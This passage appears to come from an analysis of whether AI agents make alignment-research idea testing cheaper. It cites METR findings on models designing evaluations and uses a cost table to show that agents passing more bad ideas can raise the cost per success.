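Judging an idea seems to be harder for AI models than running the experiment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America adds that newer models are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were clearly below it.

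Suppose agents cut the cost of a small test from $275,000 to $75,000, including the researcher who supervises them. The table shows what happens to the 60 ideas in the example if the cost of a full test stays the same.

| Who runs the small tests | Bad ideas that pass | Full tests | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10% | 7 | $33 million |
| Agents, equally accurate | 10% | 7 | $21 million |
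| Agents, less accurate | 30% | 19 | $48 million |

The small tests become 73 percent cheaper, but the cost per success falls by only 38 percent because the full tests now account for most of it. If the agents let through 30 percent of bad ideas, each success costs more than it did before the lab used agents. In this example, agents save money only if they let through fewer than about 19 percent of bad ideas.

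When tests take fewer resources, people may also try weaker ideas. In an online discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, one participant said they could test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before. If the same happened in alignment research, a lab could run several times as many tests and learn little more.

Agents probably strengthen the case for a reserve, but mainly for ideas they can test with a small model and a clear measurement. A lab could check whether its agents are accurate enough by giving them some ideas that researchers have already tested thoroughly and found not to work, without revealing those results, and counting how many the agents pass.
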